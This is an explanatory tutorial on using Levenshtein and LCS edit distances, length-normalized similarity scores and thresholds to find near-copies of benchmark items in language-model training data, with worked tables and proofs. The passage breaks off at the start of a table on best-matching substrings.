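# Edit-distance thresholds for finding near-copies of benchmark items in AI training data

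## Copies of test questions in training data, and why string distance is used to find them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an agreed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question or task, with its answer if it has one, is a benchmark item, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. People care about the score because they take it as an estimate of how the model would do on problems of the same kind that were not in its training data.

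That reading is wrong when the model was trained on the items. Developers train a language model on text in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens, many of them from web pages. In post-training, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, worked solutions and problems with checkable answers. Contamination means that the training data from either stage includes a benchmark item, or a text similar enough to an item to raise the model's score on it.

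*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines the damage from contamination as Δ = s − s₀, where s is a model's expected score on problems like those in the benchmark and s₀ is its expected score if nothing related to the benchmark had reached its training data. A published score estimates only s, so two models can tie on a leaderboard even when Δ accounts for much more of one model's score than the other's.

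Leaked questions may also not raise a score at all. In *Olmo 3*, the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that GSM8K had leaked completely into their data, yet a model did better on GSM8K after they cleaned the data. They cite the explanation that the leaked problems had a different format from the test. A copy is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but it does not by itself show that the score is too high.

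### How items get in

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open language models, lists three ways that test questions get into training data: through web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark.

Web crawls can bring test questions into training data without anyone being careless, because they collect the questions along with other text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) notes that the crawl of Tamil web pages used for a Tamil language model contains translated Wikipedia articles, news and exam material.

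Reusing datasets can add half a benchmark to training data at once. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the post-training data of Olmo 3. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

Synthetic data is text that one language model writes for another to learn from. If the generating model has memorized a benchmark question, it may reproduce that question in the text it writes. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports verified contamination in 17 of the 159.6 million documents in its pretraining corpus. All of it came from GSM8K and MMLU questions that the generating model had reproduced word for word.

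In the *K2-Horizon* data all three kinds of source turned up. The team removed 88,625 documents, and about two thirds of them came from four datasets: one of synthetic texts on data science, one of public instruction-style data, and two of web text. As a share of the whole this is tiny. The worst-affected dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents. But benchmarks are tiny too. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a corpus of a hundred million documents could hold every one of them and the contaminated share would be about 0.001%. A low rate is therefore little comfort until one knows which benchmarks the matches belong to. (In this case 84.6% of the matches were with MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.)

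### One item and four altered copies

If leaked items stayed intact, finding them would be easy. People retype them, though, and translate them, and models rephrase them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a pretraining corpus in 36 languages, lists exact duplicates, near-duplicates, paraphrases and translations as the forms in which benchmark text turns up in web data. An invented item makes the differences concrete:

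> A train travels 60 miles in 2 hours. What is its average speed in miles per hour?

It has 17 words and 81 characters. Suppose that a training corpus contains four texts that resemble it.

- **(a)** The same text with "covers" in place of "travels".
- **(b)** The same text with "80" in place of "60".
- **(c)** The same text after the words "Please help me solve this problem: ".
- **(d)** "Find the mean velocity, in mph, of a locomotive that goes 60 miles over a two-hour trip."

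Variants (a) and (c) are near-duplicates, which are copies with small changes of wording, punctuation or format. Variant (d) is a semantic duplicate, which poses the same problem in different words. Variant (b) is a changed instance, which keeps the item's template but has different numbers and a different answer, 40 miles per hour instead of 30.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) sorts altered copies by how they were changed. "Noising" changes the surface of an item, as in (a) and (d). "Augmenting" adds context, as in (c). "Masking" deletes part of an item, for instance the question but not its answer. Variant (b) fits none of these well, because it does not directly indicate the right answer to the original.

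### From exact matching to edit distance

Decontamination means finding contaminating texts and removing them from the training data. The most obvious method is to look for exact copies. Checking whether two whole texts are equal misses all four variants. Searching for the item as an unbroken string inside longer texts finds only (c).

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compares sixteen open post-training collections of maths problems, about 1.67 million problems in all, with six maths benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training problem and benchmark item without seeing any filter's results. On the pairs from collections held back for the final test, every pair that exact matching flagged was a real leak, but it found only 7% of the confirmed leaks, even though it ignored differences in spacing, capital letters and typesetting commands. The true share can be no higher than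 7%, because the confirmed leaks include only those that a broader search had already put forward.

Most developers use a looser method that looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "train travels 60" is a 3-gram of the item above. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which concerns synthetic textbooks for the late part of pretraining, counts a document as contaminated if it shares even one 13-gram with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine well-known model releases and found that every decontamination method the developers named was a form of text matching. Where the developers gave an n-gram length, it was between 10 and 20 tokens.

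Any such rule makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a text that the filter flags although it is not a copy of the item, and a false negative is a copy that the filter misses. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are copies, and recall is the share of copies that the filter flags. If a corpus holds 100 copies and a filter flags 50 texts, 40 of which are copies, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Loosening a rule usually raises recall but lowers precision. When Xin added n-gram overlap rules to exact matching, recall on the held-back collections rose from 7% to 30%, and precision fell from 100% to 70%.

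False positives arise when two texts match by coincidence or both quote an older source. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports that Quranic verses, hadith and stock instructions appeared both in its benchmarks and in thousands of training documents. One such passage matched 11,485 documents. The team reviewed these matches and set them aside before removing anything. Even an exact match can be a coincidence if the text is short. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), on a code-search benchmark for a business-software platform, reports 46 test questions that exactly matched training questions. All were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array". Xin's perfect precision for exact matching is probably partly because maths problems are longer and more specific than these titles.

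Because contamination is rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can flag more clean documents than contaminated ones. At the worst rate in the K2-Horizon data, 26 documents in every 100,000 would contain copies. A filter that caught all 26 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag about 126 documents, and roughly four in five of those would contain no copies.

N-gram matching can also miss near-copies, because a long n-gram matches only if every word in it is unchanged. Changing one word in every ten leaves most of an item intact but breaks every 13-gram in it. Shorter n-grams survive such edits better, but they also appear by chance in more unrelated texts.

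Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the changes that separate two texts, wherever they fall. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. LCS distance, named after the longest common subsequence, allows only insertions and deletions. A few small, scattered edits add little to the count, so the resemblance remains visible. Because the result is a matter of degree, developers can choose a threshold score for treating a pair as a match, and can move it if they find too many false matches or too many missed copies.

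*OpenThoughts* (2025), a paper on post-training data for reasoning models, counts the character insertions and deletions needed to turn a training sample into a test sample, and rescales the count by length. It sets the threshold for contamination at 75% similarity. It also flags any training sample that shares a 13-gram with a test item.

### Which variants should a filter catch?

Hardly anyone would dispute (a) and (c), since a model trained on either has, for practical purposes, seen the test question. The case for (d) is nearly as strong, because it is the same problem with the same answer, and Xin's reviewers would have had to label it "equivalent". However, text matching may not find it. *K2-Horizon* states that its scan will not find a paraphrased or translated item.

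Researchers disagree about whether variant (b) counts as a duplicate. Xin counts a changed instance as a different problem and considers removing it a mistake. Competition maths reuses templates, so a filter that deletes every problem with a familiar template also deletes a good deal of legitimate practice material. Spiesberger and colleagues say a training text duplicates a test item if learning to solve the one is enough to solve the other. By that definition (b) arguably counts, because a model that can divide 80 by 2 here can also divide 60 by 2. The disagreement is partly about what the benchmark is for. Practice on (b) is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to show whether a model can handle speed problems at all, but not if it is meant to show how a model copes with unfamiliar problems, because (b) has made this one familiar.

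Variant (b) differs from the item by one digit and has a different answer. Variant (d) has the same answer, though it shares little of the item's wording. String distance compares only symbols, so it places (b) very near the item and (d) far away. Any threshold high enough to flag (d) will therefore also flag (b).

None of the four variants includes an answer. Palavalli and colleagues generally do not count test questions without their answers as contamination, though they expect such text to help a model somewhat. Decon, the n-gram tool that the Olmo team wrote and the K2-Horizon team adapted, applies a stricter standard in practice. It treats a strong match on an informative question as sufficient evidence of contamination and uses the answer as supporting evidence. Ettinger and colleagues say Decon is meant to distinguish text derived from a test item from both noise and the item's own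 sources. For example, an encyclopedia article on the Eiffel Tower is not a leak if it shares a long passage with a reading-comprehension item because the item's writer took the passage from the article.

### Two uses of a flag

Each flag pairs a training text with a test item, and developers can act on either one. More often, they remove the training text. The K2-Horizon team removes the whole document rather than just the matching lines, so it loses a full document of training data with every false positive, while a false negative leaves a copy for the model to learn from.

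The other option is to leave the training data alone and mark the test item as compromised, which is the only option once training is over. *Agaram 2.5B* had removed matching documents beforehand, but its list of benchmarks did not cover every set on which it later reported results. It therefore later measured what fraction of each test item's 13-token windows occurred anywhere in the pretraining data, and counted the item as clean if the fraction was below 5%. With this approach, a false positive removes a usable test item, which is a serious loss for a benchmark of thirty questions, and a false negative lets a compromised item pass as clean.

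*Hubble* (2025) is a set of models for studying what language models memorise. Its developers planted chosen texts in the pretraining data and had to know exactly how often each one occurred there. For longer passages, they searched the corpus and removed documents with large overlaps. Test questions were usually so short that removing every matching document risked discarding too much data, so they dropped from the experiment any question that already appeared verbatim in the corpus.

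## How Levenshtein and LCS distances work

An edit-distance filter first computes the distance between a training text and a test item, whether the developer wants to delete the training text or set aside the test item. This distance depends only on the two strings of symbols, so the calculation is the same for pretraining and post-training data.

Both distances count single-symbol edits, but only Levenshtein distance allows substitutions. Replacing a letter therefore counts as one edit in Levenshtein distance and two in LCS distance. A symbol may be a character, a word or a token. Characters include spaces and punctuation marks, as in the train item's 81 characters.

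Levenshtein (1965) introduced Levenshtein distance in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, a paper on codes that let a receiver repair a damaged message. Later authors have used the name inconsistently. The textbook chapter *Serial Computations of Levenshtein Distances* uses it for the count of insertions and deletions alone. *A Lower Bound on the List-Decodability of Insdel Codes* (2022) does the same, but notes that Levenshtein's own definition includes substitutions. The documentation of RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing strings, calls the count of insertions and deletions the Indel distance.

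The difference can decide whether a filter flags a pair. Variant (a) of the train item replaces "travels" with "covers". The Levenshtein distance between those two words is 4 and their LCS distance is 7, so a filter with a limit of five edits would flag the pair if it used Levenshtein distance but not if it used LCS distance.

### Filling in the table by hand

Four edits turn "travels" into "covers", so the distance between them is at most 4. Deleting the "t" gives "ravels", and then substituting "c" for "r" gives "cavels", "o" for "a" gives "covels", and "r" for "l" gives "covers". Proving that three edits are not enough is harder, because there are far too many sequences of edits to try them all. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, gave a method that always finds the minimum number of edits. According to Navarro's *A Guided Tour to Approximate String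 Matching*, researchers in different fields rediscovered the algorithm many times.

The method starts by replacing sequences of edits with alignments. An alignment places one word above the other and draws lines between letters in the top word and letters in the bottom word. Each letter has at most one line, and no two lines cross. A line between identical letters means that the letter stays, which adds nothing to the distance. A line between different letters is a substitution. A letter without a line is deleted if it is in the top word and inserted if it is in the bottom word.

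Making an alignment's edits one at a time gives an edit sequence with the same cost. Wagner and Fischer proved that every edit sequence also has a corresponding alignment with an equal or lower cost. An alignment records only each letter's final outcome, so it leaves out wasted edits, such as changing a letter twice or inserting one and later deleting it. The minimum cost is therefore the same for alignments and edit sequences.

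Now let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of "travels" and the first j letters of "covers". Turning i letters into an empty string takes i deletions, and building j letters from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. When neither piece is empty, look at the last letter of each. The cheapest alignment must do one of the following:

- It joins the two last letters with a line. The cost is D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the letters differ.
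- It leaves the last letter of the "travels" piece without a line. The cost is D(i − 1, j) + 1, for the deletion.
- It leaves the last letter of the "covers" piece without a line. The cost is D(i, j − 1) + 1, for the insertion.

Nothing else is possible, because if both letters had lines to other partners, those lines would cross. This gives the recurrence

D(i, j) = min( D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 ),

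where c is 0 if the i-th letter of the first word is the same as the j-th letter of the second, and 1 if it is not. Each cell of the table depends only on the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally above and to the left. Anyone can therefore fill it in row by row, beginning with the row and column of starting values.

| | | c | o | v | e | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
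| **t** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **r** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **a** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **v** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **e** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **l** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **s** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the cell where row "t" meets column "c", the letters differ, so the diagonal neighbour gives 0 + 1 and the other two neighbours give 1 + 1 each. The smallest result is 1, so the cell's value is 1. Where row "v" meets column "v", the letters match, so the diagonal neighbour gives its own value, 3, unchanged. The cell above gives 4 and the one to the left gives 5, so the value is 3. The bottom right cell holds the distance between the whole words, which is 4.

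Stepping back from that last cell, each time to a neighbour that produced the current value, recovers the edits. The path keeps "s", substitutes "r" for "l", and keeps "e" and "v". It then turns "tra" into "co" with one deletion and two substitutions. Any of the three letters can be deleted, so three alignments share the minimum distance.

Comparing texts of m and n symbols means filling m × n cells, and the running time is proportional to that product. For the train item and variant (a), that is 81 × 80 = 6,480 cells. A computer can fill these almost instantly, but repeating the comparison for every item and every document in a large corpus would take far too long, so filters first use faster searches to pick out candidate pairs. Cassis, Kociumaka and Wellnitz (2023) note in *Optimal Algorithms for Bounded Weighted Edit Distance* that no algorithm can do substantially better than quadratic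 time in the worst case unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in complexity theory, is false.

Memory is less of a problem. Each row of the table depends only on the one above, so, as Navarro points out, a program that needs only the distance can use memory proportional to the shorter text. Stepping back through the table requires keeping all of it, or at least the part around the path.

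### LCS distance

A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting some of its symbols and keeping the rest in order. "Travels" and "covers" share the letters "v", "e", "r" and "s". The "r" comes before the "v" and "e" in "travels" but after them in "covers", so a common subsequence that includes "r" cannot include "v" or "e". The longest common subsequence is therefore "ves", which has three letters.

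Its length fixes the LCS distance. If two texts have m and n symbols and their longest common subsequence has length LCS, then

LCS distance = m + n − 2 · LCS.

*Mutually Uncorrelated Codes for DNA Storage* (2018) gives a short proof that the longest common subsequence determines the fewest insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another. Deleting a symbol that was inserted earlier wastes edits, so the proof only considers sequences of edits that never do this. The symbols of the first text that survive appear in the same order in the second, so they form a common subsequence. If the texts have m and n symbols and ℓ survive, there are m − ℓ deletions and n − ℓ insertions, or m + n − 2ℓ edits. Conversely, any common subsequence of length ℓ gives a sequence of that many edits, which deletes the rest of the first text and then inserts the rest of the second. The number of edits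 is therefore smallest when the common subsequence is longest. For "travels" and "covers", the longest is "ves", so the distance is 7 + 6 − 2 · 3 = 7.

A program can find the LCS length with a table of the same size. Let L(i, j) be the length for the first i symbols of one text and the first j of the other. L(i, j) is 0 if either piece is empty, L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if the last symbols match, and otherwise the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1). Wagner and Fischer got the same result from their own table by giving a substitution a weight of 2, equal to a deletion plus an insertion.

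The LCS distance is never smaller than the Levenshtein distance and never more than twice as large. Any sequence of insertions and deletions is also allowed under Levenshtein distance, so the Levenshtein minimum cannot be higher. Replacing each substitution in a shortest Levenshtein sequence with a deletion and an insertion gives a sequence with at most twice as many edits, so the LCS distance cannot be more than double. For "travels" and "covers", the Levenshtein distance is 4, so the LCS distance must be between 4 and 8. It is 7, because three of the four Levenshtein edits are substitutions and each becomes two edits.

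The LCS distance between two strings can be as low as their Levenshtein distance or as high as twice that. Turning "abc" into "bcd" takes one deletion and one insertion, so both distances are 2. Changing "6" to "8" gives a Levenshtein distance of 1 and an LCS distance of 2.

As a result, LCS distance penalizes replaced words more than added ones, and the two measures can rank the same texts differently. Suppose one training text is variant (a) and another reads "A fast train travels 60 miles" and then continues as the item does. The second text is five insertions away from the item, so its distance is 5 under either measure. Variant (a) is closer to the item by Levenshtein distance, at 4, but further away by LCS distance, at 7.

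### Three properties of a metric

Both measures are metrics, so they behave in some respects like distances on a map. The course note *Minimal Edit Distance is a distance metric* proves the metric properties directly from sequences of edits, and its arguments work for both measures.

- **The distance is zero only for identical texts.** Identical texts need no edits. If two texts are at distance zero, then a sequence of no edits turns one into the other, so they must have been identical.
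- **The distance is the same in both directions.** Run a sequence of edits backwards. Each insertion becomes a deletion, each deletion an insertion, and each substitution the opposite substitution, so the number of edits stays the same. The way back is therefore never longer than the way there, and the same holds with the two texts exchanged.
- **A detour is never shorter.** For texts A, B and C, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This is the triangle inequality. To prove it, edit A into B and then B into C. Together those edits turn A into C, and the cheapest sequence can only be as long or shorter.

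Because both distances are symmetric, a filter gets the same number whichever text it treats as the original. By the triangle inequality, two copies that are each within k edits of an item are within 2k edits of each other. Small changes can still add up, so a copy may fall within a filter's limit while a lightly edited version of that copy falls outside it.

### How small and how large the distance can be

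An insertion or deletion changes a text's length by one symbol, and a substitution leaves it unchanged. Turning a text of m symbols into one of n symbols therefore takes at least |m − n| edits by either measure. Variant (c), which puts 35 characters in front of an intact copy of the item, is at distance exactly 35. The bound also lets a program reject some pairs by comparing only their lengths. For example, a text of 300 characters cannot be within 50 edits of an 81-character item.

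The Levenshtein distance is never more than the length of the longer text. Substituting symbols one by one until the shorter text runs out, then inserting or deleting the remainder, takes at most one edit for each symbol of the longer text. LCS distance can be as high as m + n, the sum of the two lengths, because two texts with no symbol in common require deleting all of one and inserting all of the other.

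Unrelated texts usually stay below these ceilings because some letters line up by chance. Navarro fitted a formula to experiments on random text in which every symbol was equally likely. For an alphabet of 32 symbols, it puts the typical Levenshtein distance between two random texts of equal length at about 80% of that length. English uses some letters far more than others, which makes chance matches more common and lowers the figure. A distance of 60 could mean that two 80-character texts are unrelated or that two 5,000-character texts are almost the same, so filters rescale the distance by length before applying a threshold.

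### Removing shared beginnings and endings

If two texts begin or end with the same words, deleting those words from both leaves the distance between them unchanged. RapidFuzz removes these words before it computes the distance.

Removing a shared beginning from two texts doesn't change the distance between them. This needs a proof because the best alignment might pair part of the shared beginning with later text. Wang (2026), in *Bounded Weighted Edit Distance with Metric Costs*, gives an argument that is short when every edit counts as 1. Call the shared beginning P and the two texts PU and PV. Turning PU into PV takes no more edits than turning U into V, since one can leave P alone and make the same edits to the rest.

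For the opposite direction, we read an alignment of PU with PV that has the fewest edits from left to right, stopping as soon as it has passed all of P in both texts. Each step advances by at most one symbol in each text, so in at least one text we stop exactly at the end of P. We suppose that this is the first text, and that in the second the alignment has passed P and a further stretch S at the start of V.

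Up to that point, the alignment has turned P into PS. Their lengths differ by the length of S, so by the lower bound above, this took at least as many edits as S has symbols. The rest of the alignment turns U into the part of V after S. So we can turn U into V by inserting S and then following the rest of the alignment, which takes no more edits than the whole alignment. If the stopping point is instead at the end of P in the second text, we delete a stretch from the start of U rather than inserting one. The two distances are therefore equal.

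The proof uses only insertions, deletions and the length bound, so it covers both measures. It also applies to a shared ending, because reversing both texts turns the ending into a beginning without changing either distance. For example, "travels" and "covers" both end in "s", and in their table the cell for "travel" and "cover" already holds the final value, 4.

The shortcut does not work for text that the two strings share in other positions. For example, the distance between "ab" and "ba" is 2, but deleting the shared "a" from both leaves "b" and "b", which have a distance of 0.

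### When edits have different costs

So far every insertion, deletion and substitution has counted as 1, except that LCS distance in effect counts a substitution as 2. Wagner and Fischer also let an edit's weight depend on the symbols involved. In their example, spelling correction, a typist is far more likely to mistype "A" as "S" than as "Y", so the first mistake might deserve a lower weight. The distance is then the lowest total weight of any sequence of edits that turns one string into the other.

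The three metric properties still hold if the edit costs meet some conditions. Every insertion, deletion and substitution must have a positive cost, and leaving a symbol unchanged must cost nothing, so that the distance is zero exactly when the two texts are identical. Inserting a symbol must cost the same as deleting it, and substituting one symbol for another must cost the same as the reverse, so that the distance is the same in both directions.

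The table method and the removal of shared beginnings also need a triangle inequality for single edits, which means that no edit may cost more than reaching the same result through another symbol. Suppose inserting "a" costs 1 and changing "a" to "b" costs 1, but inserting "b" costs 10. An empty string can then be turned into "b" at a cost of 2, by inserting an "a" and changing it, but the table method leaves out that route and gives 10. If both texts start with an extra "a", so that "a" has to become "ab", the table method gives 2, by changing the existing "a" to "b" and inserting a new "a" before it. Removing the shared "a" would therefore change the computed distance from 2 to 10.

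Wagner and Fischer corrected such weighting schemes by lowering the weight of each edit to the smallest total weight of any series of edits with the same result, which leaves the distances unchanged. The usual weights don't need this correction because no indirect series of edits weighs less than the direct edit. In Levenshtein distance, a direct edit has weight 1 and any indirect series has weight at least 2. In LCS distance, a substitution has weight 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion.

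### The changed instance is the closer one

Variants (a) and (b) are easy to compare with the item after removing the beginning and ending that each shares with it. Variant (a) shares the beginning "A train " and the ending from the "s" of "travels" onward. This leaves "travel" to compare with "cover", which shrinks the table from 6,480 cells to 30. The Levenshtein distance is 4 and the LCS distance is 7.

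Variant (b) has "80" where the item has "60". The two texts share their first 16 characters and their last 64, so only "6" and "8" are left to compare. Leaving out the shared characters shrinks the table from 81 × 81 cells to a single cell. The Levenshtein distance between the texts is 1, and the LCS distance is 2.

By Levenshtein distance, the reworded copy is therefore four times as far from the item as the changed instance, even though the changed instance has a different answer. Replacing a verb changes several letters without altering the problem, while changing a single digit can alter the answer.

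No limit on the distance can flag (a) without also flagging (b), the changed instance. With Levenshtein distance, a limit of 1, 2 or 3 edits catches only (b), and a limit of 4 or more catches both. Xin treats a changed instance as a different problem, so under that definition the low limits flag the wrong variant and miss the right one. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' broader definition, both variants should be caught, so the limit must be at least 4. Counting words instead of characters does not separate the variants either, because each then differs from the item by one substitution.

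Since digits matter in arithmetic, edits to them can be given larger weights. Suppose that substituting one digit for another has weight 5, inserting or deleting a digit has weight 3, exchanging a digit for any other character has weight 4, and all other edits have weight 1. These weights meet all the conditions above, and they put variant (b) at 5 and variant (a) at 4, which is the order Xin would want. Raising only the weight for substituting one digit for another would not help, because deleting "6" and inserting "8" would still add up to 2.

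However, the same weighting fails on another harmless change. A copy that says "two hours" instead of "2 hours" is still the same question, but turning "2" into "two" now adds 6 to the distance, which puts this copy further from the item than the changed instance is. This happens because the weighting penalizes every edit that touches a digit, even when the number itself stays the same.

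## Turning a distance into a score that can be thresholded

Developers rescale the edit count by length into a similarity between 0 and 1 so that they can use one threshold for items of all sizes. Different developers divide by different lengths, which can change whether a filter flags a pair.

### Dividing by the longer text, the shorter text or the sum

Suppose a benchmark item has m symbols, a training text has n, and their longest common subsequence has L. Three scores are possible:

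- the longer-text score, L / max(m, n)
- the shorter-text score, L / min(m, n)
- the sum score, 2L / (m + n)

All three scores are 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no symbol in common, and they are equal when the texts are the same length. Otherwise, the longer-text score is the lowest and the shorter-text score is the highest. The sum score is the harmonic mean of the other two.

For the train item, with its 81 characters, the scores of three of the variants are as follows.

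| Variant | Length | L | Longer-text score | Sum score | Shorter-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "covers" for "travels" | 80 | 77 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (b) "80" for "60" | 81 | 80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (c) request added in front | 116 | 81 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The two formulas give nearly the same scores for (a) and (b) but different scores for (c), which contains the whole item plus 35 characters. A threshold of 0.75 flags (c) with the sum score but not with the longer-text score. At that threshold, an exact copy with added text is flagged if the addition is at most a third of the item's length with the longer-text score, or two thirds with the sum score. For the train item, those limits are 27 and 54 characters.

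This makes published thresholds easy to misapply. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the OpenThoughts paper on post-training data, print the longer-text score and use a cut-off of 75%, which they chose empirically. They call the score "Normalized Indel similarity". RapidFuzz uses the same name for something else. It divides the Indel distance by the sum of the two lengths and subtracts the result from 1. Since RapidFuzz's *Indel_impl.hpp*, the source file for the calculation, computes the distance as m + n − 2L, the similarity is

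1 − (m + n − 2L) / (m + n) = 2L / (m + n),

which is the sum score. The library's general-purpose function, `fuzz.ratio`, returns the same number multiplied by 100. In the documentation's example, RapidFuzz gives "this is a test" and "this is a test!" a score of 96.55, which is 28/29. The longer-text score would be 14/15, or 93.33.

A developer who takes the name and the 75% threshold from the paper and calls the library's function will therefore run a looser filter than the printed formula describes. The OpenThoughts filter would flag (c) with either calculation, because it also flags any shared 13-gram and (c) contains all 17 words of the item. The choice of formula matters more for a copy with both added text and scattered changes, since the changes can leave no shared 13-gram.

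Levenshtein distance needs its own rescaling. The function *levenshtein_normalized_distance* in RapidFuzz's R package (2026) divides the distance by the length of the longer text. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity that equals the longer-text score for variants (a), (b) and (c) but can be much lower for other pairs. For example, "abc" and "bcd" have the common subsequence "bc", so their longer-text score is 2/3, but their Levenshtein distance is 2, which gives a similarity of only 1/3.

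### Rescaling can break the triangle inequality

Both raw distances are metrics, so the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third text. Dividing by length can break this property. For example, changing "ab" to "aba" takes one insertion, and changing "aba" to "ba" takes one deletion. Changing "ab" directly to "ba" takes two edits under either distance.

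| Rule | "ab" to "aba" | "aba" to "ba" | Detour | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance / longer length | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Distance / sum of lengths | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

After either division the detour is shorter than the direct route. The string in the middle is longer than the other two, so the steps that involve it have larger denominators. (The OpenThoughts formula escapes this. One minus the longer-text score gives 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2 for the same strings, and it satisfies the triangle inequality for all other texts too.)

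A score that violates the triangle inequality can cause errors in search programs that use the inequality to avoid comparisons. If one training text is far from a benchmark item and a second training text is very close to the first, the inequality implies that the second is also far from the item, so the program can skip it. If the score violates the inequality, the skipped text may be a copy of the item. A filter that compares each pair directly doesn't have this problem.

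Li and Liu (2007) proposed a rescaling that keeps the property. For a distance d between texts of m and n symbols, it is

2d / (m + n + d).

For the three strings, this gives 1/3 for each of the two steps and 2/3 for the direct distance, so the two steps add up to exactly the direct distance. Proving that they never add up to less requires only the triangle inequality for the raw distance and the fact that the raw distance between two texts is at least the difference between their lengths. Let texts A, B and C have lengths x, y and z, and let a, b and c be the raw distances from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C.

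1. The fraction c / (x + z + c) grows as c grows. Since c is at most a + b, the fraction is at most (a + b) / (x + z + a + b).
2. Split that into a / (x + z + a + b) plus b / (x + z + a + b).
3. The distance b is at least y − z, so z + b is at least y. The denominator under a is therefore at least x + y + a. In the same way, x + a is at least y, so the denominator under b is at least y + z + b.
4. Smaller denominators make larger fractions, so c / (x + z + c) is at most a / (x + y + a) + b / (y + z + b). Doubling everything gives the triangle inequality for the rescaled distance.

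Switching to this form does not change which pairs a filter flags, as long as the threshold is converted to match. If u is the distance divided by the sum of lengths, the Li and Liu distance is 2u / (1 + u), which increases with u. A sum score of 0.75 corresponds to u = 0.25 and to a Li and Liu distance of 0.4. A developer can therefore search with the Li and Liu metric and report the more familiar sum score.

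### Items inside long documents

So far we have assumed that the training text is about as long as the benchmark item. This is a fair assumption for the separate questions that post-training datasets often contain, but web pages in pretraining data are usually much longer.

Suppose a page of 10,000 characters contains the train item word for word. Turning the item into the page takes at least 9,919 insertions, so the longer-text score is 0.008 and the sum score is 0.016. Most of the item's letters will also appear in the right order, scattered through an unrelated page of the same length, so that page may score almost as high and no threshold could separate the two.

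Dividing by the shorter text raises the score of the page with the copy to 1, but also raises the unrelated page's score. This score does not penalise gaps in the matching subsequence, however large they are. Comparing words instead of letters makes chance matches rarer but does not prevent them. A page of railway exercises might contain "a", "train", "miles", "in", "hours", "what", "is", "average", "speed", "in", "miles", "per" and "hour" in that order, scattered over a dozen problems. Those are 13 of the item's 17 words, for a score of 0.76.

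Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, which describes a family of models from Alibaba, used a rule of this type on both pretraining and post-training data. They deleted all symbols and punctuation, split the texts into tokens, and removed a training sequence if its LCS with some test sequence was

- at least 13 tokens long, and
- at least 0.6 times the length of the shorter sequence.

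They added this rule to n-gram matching because common expressions in maths and code were causing errors. The report calls these false negatives, but matches on common expressions would be false positives, which an extra condition can reduce.

The rule is easiest to follow if we count words instead of tokens. With the train item in lower case, the LCS is 16 words for variants (a) and (b) and 17 for (c). For (d) it is 4 words if "two-hour" is split in two: "a", "60", "miles" and "hour". Sixty per cent of the item's 17 words is 10.2, so the minimum of 13 is the stricter condition here. The rule therefore flags (a), (b) and (c) but misses (d).

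The minimum of 13 is the stricter condition when the shorter sequence has 21 tokens or fewer, so an item of 12 tokens can never trigger the rule. For longer items the 60% requirement is stricter, but it is still loose, since a hundred-token problem can match with 40 of its tokens missing. The railway exercises, with their 13 scattered words, would also meet both conditions. The rule therefore works best when the training sequences are short.

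### Finding the best-matching stretch

A better score for a long page would ignore everything outside the copy but still count every edit inside it. Sellers described a way to compute this in 1980. It finds the stretch of the page that takes the fewest edits to match the item, using almost the same table as the ordinary distance:

1. Write the item down the side and the page across the top.
2. Fill the top row with zeros instead of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A match can then begin anywhere, because skipping the start of the page costs nothing.
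3. Fill in the remaining cells with the usual recurrence.
4. Take the lowest value in the bottom row, not the value in the last cell. A match can then end anywhere, because the rest of the page costs nothing either.
5. Step back from that cell to the top row to find where the stretch begins.

Here is the table for finding "train" in the text "a tran to", with ␣ for a space.

| | | a | ␣ | t | r | a | n | ␣ | t | o |
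|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
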